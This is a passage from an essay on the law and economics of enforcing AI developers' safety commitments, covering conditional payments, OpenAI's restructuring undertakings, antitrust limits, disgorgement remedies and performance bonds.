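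English courts generally apply the penalty rule only to what a party owes for breaking a promise, not to the price agreed for keeping it. In *Makdessi*, some of the judges treated the lost instalments as part of the price, and therefore as outside the rule. Bauer argues that if courts refuse to enforce large sums agreed for breach, society loses only the cost of redrafting contracts to make the money part of the price.

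Courts may treat a charge as a penalty even when the contract words it as something else. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), a lender had waived its charge for early repayment unless the borrower was late with a payment or otherwise defaulted. The Supreme Court of California treated the charge as a penalty for lateness, since that was its real effect. Australian courts can go further, because the High Court held in *Andrews v ANZ* (2012) that the penalty rule can apply even when the payment does not depend on a breach of contract. A bonus for safety therefore has to look like a real price for something the buyer values, and an outside test is easy to describe that way.

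The buyer can use several related clauses:

- It can keep back part of each payment until the end of the contract, as building owners often do. The contract should state that the developer has not yet earned this money, because a court may be less willing to let the buyer keep a sum that already belongs to the developer.
- It can pay less for an untested version. A price of $6 per thousand queries instead of $10 reflects the lower value of the product, but the gap has to be plausible.
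- It can end the contract or, if it is a cloud supplier, cut off access to its computers. The penalty rule seldom restricts a right to terminate, but using that right may hurt the buyer or supplier as much as the developer.

Money deposited in advance works differently, because the developer has to hand it over before any breach occurs.

### A government purchase contract

Suppose a government agency wants to buy a year's access to a model for $200 million, and the developer must have an outside laboratory test every new version before releasing it to anyone. The developer would gain $60 million by skipping one test and releasing six weeks early. All figures are before tax.

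If the contract charges $80 million for a proven breach and the chance of punishment is 25%, the expected payment is $20 million, and the developer still gains $40 million on average from the breach. An American agency might not be able to use this clause, because federal purchasing rules have long required liquidated damages to be a reasonable forecast of the government's loss.

Now suppose the agency pays $120 million for the model and another $80 million when it receives the laboratory's signed report, dated before the release. A developer that skips the test gains $60 million but loses $80 million, so it is $20 million worse off. The agency doesn't have to discover that the test was skipped, because it withholds the $80 million unless it receives the report.

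This reverses the problem of low detection. With a fine, the developer benefits if nobody can prove what happened. With conditional payment, it goes unpaid until it proves that it complied. It could forge the report or find a careless laboratory, but that would have to work more than 25% of the time for the breach to pay. (A forged report would also expose it to triple damages under the False Claims Act.)

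Conditional payment is also easier to enforce than termination. If running the model for the agency costs the developer $75 million a year, losing the contract at the start of the year would cost it $125 million in profit. But the agency would lose a tool its staff rely on and might spend $50 million switching to another, so the developer may reasonably doubt that the agency would end the contract. Withholding $80 million saves the agency money and leaves the model in use, although officials who want to stay on good terms with the developer could still decide to pay.

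However, the agency has to pay for the safety condition. Waiting for the test costs the developer $60 million, so it will want a price at least $60 million higher than it would accept without the condition. Other customers and the public benefit from a tested model without contributing. A single agency may well decide that the condition is too expensive.

A buyer also can't withhold more than it has agreed to pay. If early release would earn the developer $600 million from customers around the world, losing the whole $200 million contract would not deter it. Several agencies would have to impose the same condition on contracts worth at least $600 million in total. Government purchasing can therefore secure modest commitments from developers that sell a lot to governments, but it would do little to deter a breach that could win a lasting lead over rivals.

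### The Windfall Clause

A contract can also weaken the temptation to break safety commitments by reducing what a company stands to gain. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed such a contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. AI companies would promise, before anyone knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The report measures those profits as a share of the world's total economic output, and the fraction given away rises in steps as profits grow, like tax bands.

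The clause is mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI, but it would also affect safety. Suppose breaking a promise raises a developer's chance of earning $2 trillion above the threshold by one percentage point, for an expected gain of $20 billion. If the developer has to give away half of its profits above the threshold, the expected gain falls to $10 billion. The clause would not reduce a $600 million gain from an early release, because that amount is far below the threshold.

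The penalty rule should not be an obstacle, since the payment depends on profit rather than breach. But American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and they differ over when a promise to a charity is an exception. The company's directors also have to justify the promise to shareholders. The report argues that they could, because a small chance of having to make a large donation costs the company little when it signs and may earn it goodwill.

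The more serious difficulties would come later. A developer could move profits to a related company that never signed the contract. By the time the clause applied, the developer might also be rich enough to fight any lawsuit for years, or to persuade the charity to accept less.

OpenAI once capped the returns its investors could receive, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign involving the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, notes that the 2025 restructuring removed this cap. In exchange, the nonprofit received a shareholding now valued at close to $200 billion. But the cap was removed as the company was becoming valuable enough for it to matter, which gives some reason for concern.

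### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

That restructuring also produced the most important safety contract so far between a frontier developer and public authorities. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit parent is incorporated in Delaware and holds charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have challenged the plan. In return for safety commitments, Delaware stated that it did not object, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

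An attorney general largely solves the problem of the missing counterparty. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The office owns no shares in OpenAI and does not depend on its fees, although California benefits from the company's jobs and tax revenue.

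The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors of the new company to consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders, when they decide safety and security questions. The memorandum also gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee what amounts to a right of approval over the company's safety actions, and the committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

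The memorandum sets no fine or agreed sum for breach, and Delaware's announcement does not mention one. Disputes in California go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which could order OpenAI to do what it promised and might award damages if the state could prove a loss. The attorney general also kept all other legal powers, including those over charities. But the restructuring is complete, so the state has already given OpenAI what it wanted. If OpenAI had supplied false information, the attorney general could argue that the state's promise not to object no longer holds, but reversing the restructuring of a company this large would be an extreme step.

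An agreed payment might have been awkward in any case, because the parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit. The nonprofit would owe the money, while the company under it would have profited from the breach. A better clause would make the company pay, or would automatically suspend the release until the committee approved it.

The undertakings do protect against revision. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework alone, but neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or control.

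Day-to-day enforcement depends on the nonprofit, which has a financial conflict of interest. If a breach raised the company's value by 3%, the nonprofit's $200 billion stake would rise by about $6 billion. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board. The undertakings required the nonprofit to appoint a second director, in addition to the committee's chair, to serve only on its own board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the deal, reports that Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, was appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. After his appointment, two of the nonprofit's 11 directors did not sit on the company's board.

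Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two model delays and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why it made these requests, so the delays may have come before the undertakings. The contract giving the committee its right of approval is also secret, and there is no public sign that the committee has its own staff.

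The promise to appoint another director was easy to check because it included a number and a date. The duty to consider only the mission is much harder to verify. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with it, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. The attack is good evidence of weak security, but it does not show what the directors considered when making decisions. To prove a breach, the attorney general would probably need board papers and testimony.

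California's November 2026 lawsuit over that attack does not include a claim for breach of the memorandum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, which is close to what the undertakings were meant to prevent. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state is seeking civil penalties, surrendered profits and court-ordered changes. The memorandum included no agreed sum that the state could claim for a breach.

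### Contracts between rivals

Rival developers have the expertise to notice a breach and a strong reason to object. In the earlier example, $450 million of the developer's $600 million gain came from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. If the developers had signed a contract to finish their tests before release, that $450 million would be a real loss to the rival. An agreed sum of that size could satisfy even the American penalty rule, as long as it was a reasonable forecast when they signed.

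Competition law makes a safety contract between competing AI developers risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. A shared promise to delay new models limits what customers can buy, even if its purpose is safety. Customers who paid more because of an illegal agreement can sue in American courts for three times their loss.

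American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended an agreement not to compete on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because it thought that was a question for Congress. A private system of penalties can also count against an agreement. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had organised a boycott of shops that sold copies, and fined members who broke it. The Court upheld an order against the guild, partly because the guild tried and punished violations itself.

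This suspicion is reasonable because rivals who can agree to raise a standard can also agree to keep it low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers might similarly agree not to compete on safety tests. They could also waive each other's breaches whenever all of them wanted to release early.

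The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. A joint promise to pause training or to release models on set dates looks like a restriction on output, which courts treat harshly. A promise to pass an independent body's test is easier to defend, especially if each company can still set its own prices and release dates. Developers can ask the US Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop customers from suing.

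The safest arrangement is probably for each developer to sign separately with a government or a trust, which would receive any payment instead of a rival. Each could make its promise conditional on the others making the same one, so that none would have to wait alone. But that condition brings back some of the antitrust risk, because a court may treat linked contracts as a single agreement between competitors. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting approved safety agreements from the Sherman Act, or by imposing the test on every developer by law.

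## Court orders to hand over the profits of a broken contract

If a safety contract sets no sum for breach, or a court rejects the sum as a penalty, the other party can usually claim only its own loss. New Orleans once paid a private association to fight its fires. The association saved more than $40,000 by keeping fewer men and horses and less hose than it had promised. The city found out after the contract ended and sued, but in 1891 the Supreme Court of Louisiana awarded it nothing because the city had not shown that the shortfall made any fire more damaging.

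A developer that skips a promised safety test is in much the same position as the association. Courts in England and the United States have occasionally ordered a party that broke a contract to hand over its profit, but they have kept the exception narrow.

### The case for letting a company profit from breach

The main economic defence of the ordinary rule is the theory of efficient breach. Suppose a developer agrees to build a custom model for a bank for $10 million. The work will cost $8 million, and the model will be worth $12 million to the bank. An airline then offers $20 million for the same engineers' time. If the developer switches to the airline and pays the bank $2 million for its lost benefit, the bank is as well off as if it had received the model, and the developer makes $10 million instead of $2 million. If a court took away the extra $8 million, the developer would have no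 reason to switch, and the engineers would do the less valuable job.

This argument assumes that a court can put a figure on the bank's loss, that the developer will pay it, and that nobody outside the contract will be worse off. It also assumes that breaking the contract and paying is cheaper for the developer than asking the bank for a release, because otherwise the two companies could agree to share the $8 million without anyone breaking a promise.

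Most of these premises are false when the broken promise is to run a safety test. The hospitals' contract, for example, forbids the developer to release a new version to anyone before an outside laboratory has tested it. The developer gains $600 million by releasing early, including the $3 million it saves on the test, while the hospitals' provable loss is at most about $3 million. If the untested model adds a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would cost the public $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion. The breach then does more harm than good, even though the developer could compensate the hospitals two hundred times over.

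Compensation is also uncertain, because the hospitals may never learn that the developer skipped the test. The developer could easily have asked for their consent, since it knew whom to ask. A developer that breaks its promise in secret is probably not doing so to avoid the effort of negotiating.

### A spy's royalties

The leading English exception is the House of Lords' *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000). George Blake joined British intelligence in 1944 and signed an undertaking not to disclose official information in the press or in a book. He became a Soviet agent, went to prison in 1961, escaped five years later and fled to Moscow. In 1989 he sold his autobiography to a London publisher for £150,000 in advances. Nothing in the book was still secret, so the government suffered no measurable loss. The publisher had already paid Blake about £60,000, which in practice could not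 be recovered, so the case concerned the remaining £90,000 or so.

The judges decided by four to one that the government was entitled to whatever the publisher still owed him. Counsel had found no earlier case in which a court had openly ordered someone to hand over the profits of a breach of contract. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, would allow such an order only in exceptional cases where the usual remedies are inadequate. He suggested asking whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the defendant's profit-making activity. The government did, because intelligence work depends on trust, and no member of the service should have a "financial incentive to break his undertaking".

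The same reasoning could support a claim by a defence ministry or a national health service against a developer that skipped a test. But Lord Nicholls added that a breach is not exceptional merely because it was cynical and deliberate, or because it let the wrongdoer make a more profitable contract elsewhere. A claim against a developer would therefore need something more, such as a close connection between the test and public safety.

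Lord Nicholls was more willing to let claimants recover money that the other party saved by providing less than the contract required. A shopkeeper who delivers cheaper goods than the customer ordered must refund the difference in price, even if the goods serve their purpose. He thought courts should be able to award ordinary damages for services in a similar way. The hospitals might therefore recover about $3 million for the missing test without showing that the model was dangerous, but the developer would still keep $597 million.

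Lord Hobhouse dissented. He thought the government was really asking the court to punish Blake for his past crimes, and he warned that extending the remedy to commercial contracts would be very disruptive. The government could have sought an injunction before the book came out. Hospitals could also seek one if they learned in time that a developer was about to release an untested model, but a developer can release a model much faster than a publisher can print a book.

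### A reasonable price for permission

English courts can sometimes award part of the profit instead. In *Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes* (1974), a builder put up houses in breach of a covenant that protected a neighbouring estate. The houses did not reduce the estate's value, but the judge awarded 5% of the builder's expected profit as a reasonable price for permission to build. Five per cent of the AI developer's $600 million would be $30 million, or ten times the cost of the test.

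The UK Supreme Court restricted such awards in *Morris-Garner v One Step* (2018). Karen Morris-Garner had co-founded a business that supported young people leaving care. When she sold her half for £3.15 million, she promised not to compete, but she had already set up a rival company. She and her partner later sold that company for £12.8 million. The lower courts allowed One Step to claim the price it could have charged for releasing her from the promise. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for a judge to measure One Step's actual financial loss (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2018).

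*Supreme Court curtails negotiating damages* (West, 2018) explains that courts can now award the price of permission only if the broken obligation protected an asset with economic value, typically land or confidential information. A promise to keep a hospital's data secret might qualify, but a right to have a model tested probably would not, because it gives the hospital nothing comparable to sell or license. Stewarts' *Negotiating damages* adds that a claimant cannot get this award just because its loss is hard to prove, and that the award is not meant to strip the wrongdoer of its gains. *Morris-Garner* left the *Blake* remedy available in exceptional cases, so English law now offers very little between compensation for proven loss and an award of the whole profit.

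### Water that Nebraska owed Kansas

The most important American example is *Kansas v. Nebraska et al* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a river shared by two states. Under a 1943 agreement, Nebraska may use about 49% of the water in the Republican River basin and Kansas, downstream, about 40%. In 2005 and 2006 Nebraska used roughly 17% more than its share. Kansas lost $3.7 million, but Nebraska gained considerably more because the water was worth more on its farms. Nebraska could therefore have paid for Kansas's loss and still profited. The Court called this "nearly a recipe for breach" and ordered Nebraska to pay the $3.7 million plus $1.8 million of its gain.

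Nebraska had not deliberately broken the agreement, but the majority considered its conduct reckless and thought recklessness justified taking some of the profit. The state had planned to cut groundwater pumping by only 5%, with no evidence that this would be enough. It had also left enforcement to local boards made up mostly of irrigators, who benefited from the pumping and faced no sanction if they missed the target. A developer takes a similar risk if it announces a launch date that leaves too little time for testing and lets staff with launch bonuses decide whether to wait.

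The order may not have made the breach unprofitable. Nobody established the exact gain, but if it was three times Kansas's loss, or $11.1 million, Nebraska kept $5.6 million after paying both sums. Kansas had suggested awards of up to about $25 million. The Court thought a small award was enough because Nebraska had since passed stricter rules and complied with the agreement, and because the Court could order full disgorgement if Nebraska broke the agreement again. This award was lenient by the standard of Becker's calculation, although Nebraska could hardly have hidden its water use the way a developer can hide a skipped test.

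Three of the nine justices objected to any disgorgement. Justice Thomas wrote that American law does not generally offer this remedy for breach of contract, and that the $1.8 million had no identifiable relation to Nebraska's profits. The majority relied partly on its special authority over disputes between states and on Congress's approval of the agreement, which made it federal law, and neither would help a hospital suing a developer.

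### Applying § 39 to a skipped test

The best basis for a claim to the profits of a broken contract, for an ordinary American contract, is § 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), which courts do not have to follow. Under the wording Open Casebook reproduces, a claimant must show that a deliberate breach produced a profit and that damages give "inadequate protection" to what the contract promised. The claimant can then ask for the profit instead of damages.

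The breach must be deliberate. A developer that releases a model knowing that no laboratory has tested it clearly meets this requirement. The official comments, as the U.S. Supreme Court describes them, also cover someone who knowingly risks violating the other side's rights, but not someone who is merely careless or who tries to perform and fails. A developer could keep its profits if the laboratory ran most of the tests and missed one by mistake. It could also argue that it honestly regarded the release as a minor update that needed no test. Emails warning managers that the contract probably required one would seriously weaken that defence.

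The profit must result from the breach. Under Section 39, it includes both saved expenses and further gains that the developer would not have made without the breach. The hospitals could claim profits from sales to other customers only because their contract forbids release to anyone before the test. If the developer had promised only to test the versions it supplied to the hospitals, it would have been free to sell an untested version to everyone else, and nearly all of the $600 million would fall outside the claim. Even with the broader promise, the hospitals would have to separate what the developer gained by releasing early from what the model would have earned anyway.

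The claim would most likely fail on the requirement that damages be inadequate. Under Section 39, damages are ordinarily inadequate when they won't buy a full equivalent of the promised performance elsewhere. In an illustration Hayward quotes, a farmer sells his whole carrot crop to a buyer who wants to be its exclusive distributor. If the farmer sold some of the crop to another distributor, the buyer could buy other carrots but not the lost exclusivity. The hospitals, by contrast, can pay a laboratory $3 million to find out whether their model is safe.

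The hospitals could reply that they were promised a test before anyone used the model, and that no laboratory can provide this after the release. This is a good argument, and it is stronger if the laboratory needs the developer's cooperation. But a court may conclude that the hospitals' interest extends only to the version they use, and that the danger to other people is a matter for regulators. A government buyer with a duty to protect the public would have a better answer to that objection.

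Even a claimant that met every requirement would need a court willing to apply § 39. At a meeting of the American Law Institute (2005), which publishes the Restatements, the section was introduced as "something of an innovation", though one whose illustrations all came from real cases. In *Kansas v. Nebraska*, Justice Scalia cited it as an example of a Restatement describing what its authors wanted the law to be. Courts applying California law may be more receptive. In *Foster Poultry Farms v. SunTrust Bank* (2010), a federal appeals court applying that law accepted that an award in a contract case can be based on the defendant's gain instead of the claimant's loss, but the decision was unpublished and does not bind other courts. Many software contracts also cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees paid, and a court might apply the cap to a claim for profits.

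### Musk's claim to OpenAI's "wrongful gains"

Elon Musk sought a far larger sum from OpenAI, which he had helped found and given $38 million. He sued in 2024, alleging that the company and its leaders had broken a promise that it would remain a nonprofit. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves at his expense. He accused Microsoft, a major investor, of helping them. A claim for breach of trust is easier in one respect than a claim under § 39, because making trustees surrender their profits is a standard remedy and the claimant doesn't have to prove a loss.

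In January 2026 Musk's lawyers put the "wrongful gains" at between $79 billion and $134 billion, Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reports. Up to $109.43 billion of this was to come from OpenAI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI’s attempt to exclude Musk’s damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026) reports that Musk's expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, credited him with 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. If $109.43 billion was 75% of the value Wazzan used, that value was about $146 billion. Investors then valued the company at $500 billion, so Wazzan probably applied his percentages only to the nonprofit's share of it.

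AI-Radar's *Musk vs. OpenAI* lists four factors behind the percentages: Musk's donations, the stake in OpenAI proposed for him in 2017, his current stake in his company xAI, and his contributions of time and reputation. These factors may show what a founder could have negotiated, but they don't show how much of OpenAI's later value came from Musk rather than from its researchers, other investors or Microsoft's computers, or how much came from breaking the alleged promise. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Wazzan's opinions. Drew, in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*, reports that the judge was sceptical at the hearing.

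On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, so the court never decided whether the claim or the calculation was sound. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal.

The case therefore set no precedent for taking a developer's profits after it breaks a safety promise. The alleged promise concerned OpenAI's structure, and the company denied that Musk's donations came with any commitment to remain a nonprofit. But the time limits could matter for safety contracts. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had known about the conduct as early as 2021. A customer that learns of a skipped test and waits several years to see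 whether the model causes harm could lose its claim in the same way.

### Overdeterrence, windfalls and uncertainty

Critics worry that disgorgement would deter useful breaches as well as harmful ones. Campbell, in *A Relational Critique of the Third Restatement of Restitution § 39*, objects to treating breach of contract as a "wrong" and defends compensation for loss. A developer that had to give up every gain from a breach might, for example, turn down the airline's $20 million and build the bank's less valuable model.

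Melvin Eisenberg, an American contract scholar, replies that a company seldom knows how much the other side values its promise. The developer may think the bank would lose $2 million when it would actually lose $15 million, and a breach that looked efficient would then be wasteful. Richard Brooks (2006), in *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis*, argues that efficiency does not require letting the party that wants to breach decide. The bank could choose between receiving its model and taking the developer's gain from not building it. The developer would gain $10 million by making $12 million from the airline instead of $2 million from the bank. The bank would choose that gain over the model's $2 million benefit, and the engineers would still go to the airline. But the developer would need to keep part of the gain to have a reason to tell the bank about the offer.

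Brooks's solution works well for the bank but badly for a safety test, because the hospitals would take the $600 million and leave the public exposed to an untested model, as they would with an agreed sum.

The objection to windfalls applies to this example, because the hospitals would receive two hundred times their loss. If forty other customers held the same promise, a court would also have to decide who got the money. But leaving the $600 million with the developer would reward the breach, and the prospect of a large award gives customers a reason to check whether the tests took place. A contract could send most of the money to a public safety fund and leave the claimant enough to make suing worthwhile. By the time of the trial, Musk was asking for something similar, with more than $130 billion going to OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

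The objection that this remedy creates uncertainty is harder to answer. Lord Nicholls doubted that the remedy would unsettle ordinary business, because courts would rarely use it. Eisenberg would make it more predictable by listing kinds of contract for which disgorgement is always appropriate, including those that serve interests other than profit and those whose breach affects outsiders. A promise to run a safety test could fit both descriptions, but courts have not adopted his list.

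For an AI developer, uncertainty is more likely to make disgorgement too weak than too strong. Suppose the developer gains $600 million from a breach. If it expects a 25% chance that the hospitals will discover and prove the breach, and a 10% chance that a court will then award them the whole profit, its expected payment is only $15 million. The hospitals can make such an award more likely by stating in the contract that the test also protects the public and that damages would not be an adequate remedy, although a court would not have to agree.

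## Bonds, escrow and deferred pay

By the time a court orders a developer to pay $600 million, the developer may have spent the money or gone bankrupt. It may also have pledged its computers to lenders, who get paid before other creditors. A bond avoids this problem because the developer provides the money before any breach. Deferred pay works similarly for executives.

### When a company cannot pay

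A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full sum a court or regulator could impose. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Similarly, an AI developer with $20 billion in assets that causes a $200 billion loss can pay only the first $20 billion. The remaining $180 billion costs it nothing, so it has no financial reason to prevent that part of the loss.

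Suppose a $500 million safeguard would reduce the chance of such a disaster from 3% to 2%. This would save the public $2 billion on average. But the developer's expected payment would fall by only $200 million, from $600 million to $400 million, so it would not buy the safeguard. The developer may also build a model it would not have built if it had to cover the whole risk.

Shavell shows that the problem is smaller if the law holds a company liable only for carelessness. If buying the safeguard frees the developer from all liability, it saves the full $600 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. But if victims could prove that the safeguard was missing less than about 83% of the time, skipping it would again be cheaper.

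Fines are also limited by what the developer can pay. With a 25% chance of punishment, a developer with $20 billion can expect to lose at most $5 billion, so no fine would deter a breach that gained it $10 billion. The developer's market value can overstate what it could pay. Investors might value it at $500 billion, but most of that is a forecast of future profits, which could disappear after a disaster.

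If a model helped someone release a disease that killed much of the population, there might be no working court to enforce a penalty and little use for the money. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that lawsuits cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent harm larger than its resources. They recommend adding safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

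A penalty for an AI developer therefore has to apply when the developer skips a test, because after a disaster it may be too late. Penalizing skipped tests also helps with overconfident developers. Van der Merwe and co-authors warn that when companies face only liability for harm, those keenest to release models may be the ones that wrongly believe their models are safe. Because such a developer doesn't expect a disaster, it would ignore a penalty for causing one, but it could hardly ignore a penalty for failing to file a test report.

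### How a bond for an AI developer could work

A performance bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that a company provides in advance and forfeits if it breaks an obligation. Suppose a law requires a developer to provide a $2 billion bond and have an outside laboratory test its model before releasing it.

The regulator sets the size of the bond, which should be at least the break-even penalty, meaning the gain from a breach divided by the chance of punishment. A $2 billion bond is enough to deter a breach that would gain the developer $600 million if the chance of punishment is at least 30%. The regulator should review the amount every year.

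An independent custodian, such as a bank with no stake in the developer, holds the money. The custodian should invest it in short-term government debt and never in the developer's own shares, which would lose value just when the bond was needed. If the developer goes bankrupt, the law should prevent its other creditors from claiming the bond.

The trigger for forfeiture should be something outsiders can check, such as a missing report. The developer could forfeit the whole bond if it releases the model without the laboratory's signed report, or $20 million if the report is a week late.

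An independent panel decides whether the developer has breached. The developer can appeal to a court, but the custodian keeps the money until the appeal ends, so the developer gains nothing by delaying. The bond should be based on a statute, because a court might treat a purely contractual forfeiture as an unenforceable penalty. Forfeited money should go to the general treasury, since a panel or regulator that kept it would have a reason to find breaches.

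The custodian returns the developer's money once the period for discovering a breach has ended, perhaps two years after the developer withdraws the model. One bond could cover several models in succession, but after a forfeiture the developer would have to refill it before releasing another model. If the custodian returns the money too early, a breach discovered later will go unpunished unless the developer can still pay a fine.

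### What a $2 billion bond costs

Depositing $2 billion costs the developer only the yearly expense of tying up the money, called the carrying cost. Suppose the developer's cost of capital, the yearly return it must pay to the people who finance it, is 12%. If the custodian earns 4% on government debt and passes this on, the carrying cost is the other 8%, or $160 million a year. For a company that could earn 25% by investing in its next model, it would be $420 million a year.

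The deposit's carrying cost doesn't deter a breach, because the developer pays it whether or not it keeps its promise. If breaking the promise gains $600 million and carries a 40% chance of forfeiting a $2 billion deposit, the expected forfeiture is $800 million, so a breach leaves the developer $200 million worse off on average. This is true whether the deposit costs it $160 million a year or nothing. A good design therefore puts a large sum at risk while keeping the carrying cost low.

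The carrying cost affects who can develop models. A company with $40 billion in yearly sales could easily afford $160 million a year, but a start-up might have to stop developing models. A bond large enough to cover the $200 billion disaster would cost $16 billion a year at the same rate, assuming a company could raise the money at all. Bonds are therefore suited to deterring particular breaches but can't cover the full cost of a catastrophe.

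### Cash, sureties, letters of credit and insurance

A developer can provide the guarantee in several ways. With cash escrow, it deposits the full sum. With a surety bond, a specialist company promises to pay and, if it has to, recovers the money from the developer. With a letter of credit, a bank makes a similar promise and usually pays on demand. The costs below assume invented yearly fees of 2% for a surety and 1.5% for a bank.

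| Form of guarantee | Yearly cost for $2 billion | Who bears the loss after a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash escrow | $160 million | The developer | Ties up money |
| Surety bond | $40 million | The developer, or the surety if the developer is bankrupt | The surety may refuse to sell it or may dispute the claim |
| Letter of credit | $30 million | The developer, or the bank if the developer is bankrupt | Uses up the developer's ability to borrow |
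| Compulsory insurance | Depends on the risk | Mostly the insurer | The developer may take less care |

Sureties and banks are cheaper for the developer than a cash deposit because they put up money only after a breach. They also have a reason to check the developer's finances and perhaps its testing. But if they think the developer might not repay them, they may demand collateral, which brings back much of the cost of a cash deposit. They may also refuse to provide a bond or guarantee. The head of M&K Oil, a small Wyoming producer, told Cowboy State Daily that his company had tried several times to buy a surety bond without success and had to deposit the full sum in cash (*Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil*, 2025).

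Insurance is much less suitable for deliberate breaches, because an insured company generally doesn't have to repay its insurer. If a policy covered the $2 billion forfeiture, the developer could skip the test and keep its $600 million. Insurers normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing for this reason. Compulsory insurance makes more sense for accidents, where it can make a company with few assets pay for more of the risk it creates.

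*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives an example of someone with $100,000 in assets who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. When the insurer can observe how careful the person is, reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability for someone without insurance. When the insurer cannot observe care, the premium is the same however careful the person is, and insurance makes people less careful than they would be without it.

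An AI insurer could easily check whether a developer had tested a model, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer's staff took warning signs seriously. Van der Merwe and co-authors add that insurers usually cap what they pay and may be unable to price an unprecedented catastrophe, and that some researchers think insurers' influence on safety is overstated. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note a similar gap in nuclear power, where the US Price-Anderson Act limits liability for accidents to the insurance available to the industry, although an accident could cost more.

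A government could instead require each developer to own a minimum amount of assets. This wouldn't make insured companies careless, but Shavell points out that it would exclude some companies that ought to operate. A company may be able to pay for the average harm it causes but not for the worst accident. In AI, a high minimum would also protect the largest developers from new competitors.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

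The best evidence on bonds comes from the oil industry. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it to prevent leaks. An owner that goes bankrupt leaves an orphan well, which the state has to plug. A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas producer to provide a bond or another financial guarantee. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studied the law's effects.

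The state had assigned each producer a month to renew its yearly licence, and the bond requirement applied from the first renewal after the rule took effect in March 2002. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones whose renewal month had not yet come. Producers could not choose their month, so differences between the groups were probably due to the bond.

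Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that the requirement raised the share of producers leaving the industry by about five percentage points, from a base of roughly 11%. Most of those that left were small. The yearly exit rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of producers and from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth. Oil and gas output from the smaller 80% of producers fell by about 5%. Licence renewals had no measurable effect on output in the three years before or after.

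The environmental results were larger. Departing producers orphaned about 3 wells a month after the law, down from about 16, and the rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. These before-and-after figures are weaker evidence than the comparison by renewal month, but the drop in orphan wells remained when Boomhower allowed for a trend over time. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, says that violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not large ones, and that the drillers with the worst records left the market. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

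The study is good evidence that bonds deter companies that would otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy. It is weaker evidence that a bond would do much to deter a rich developer, because large oil producers could already pay for their wells and hardly changed their behaviour. For a developer with $20 billion, the main benefit of a $2 billion bond would be faster and more certain payment. The bond would matter more for a developer that was losing money or had borrowed heavily.

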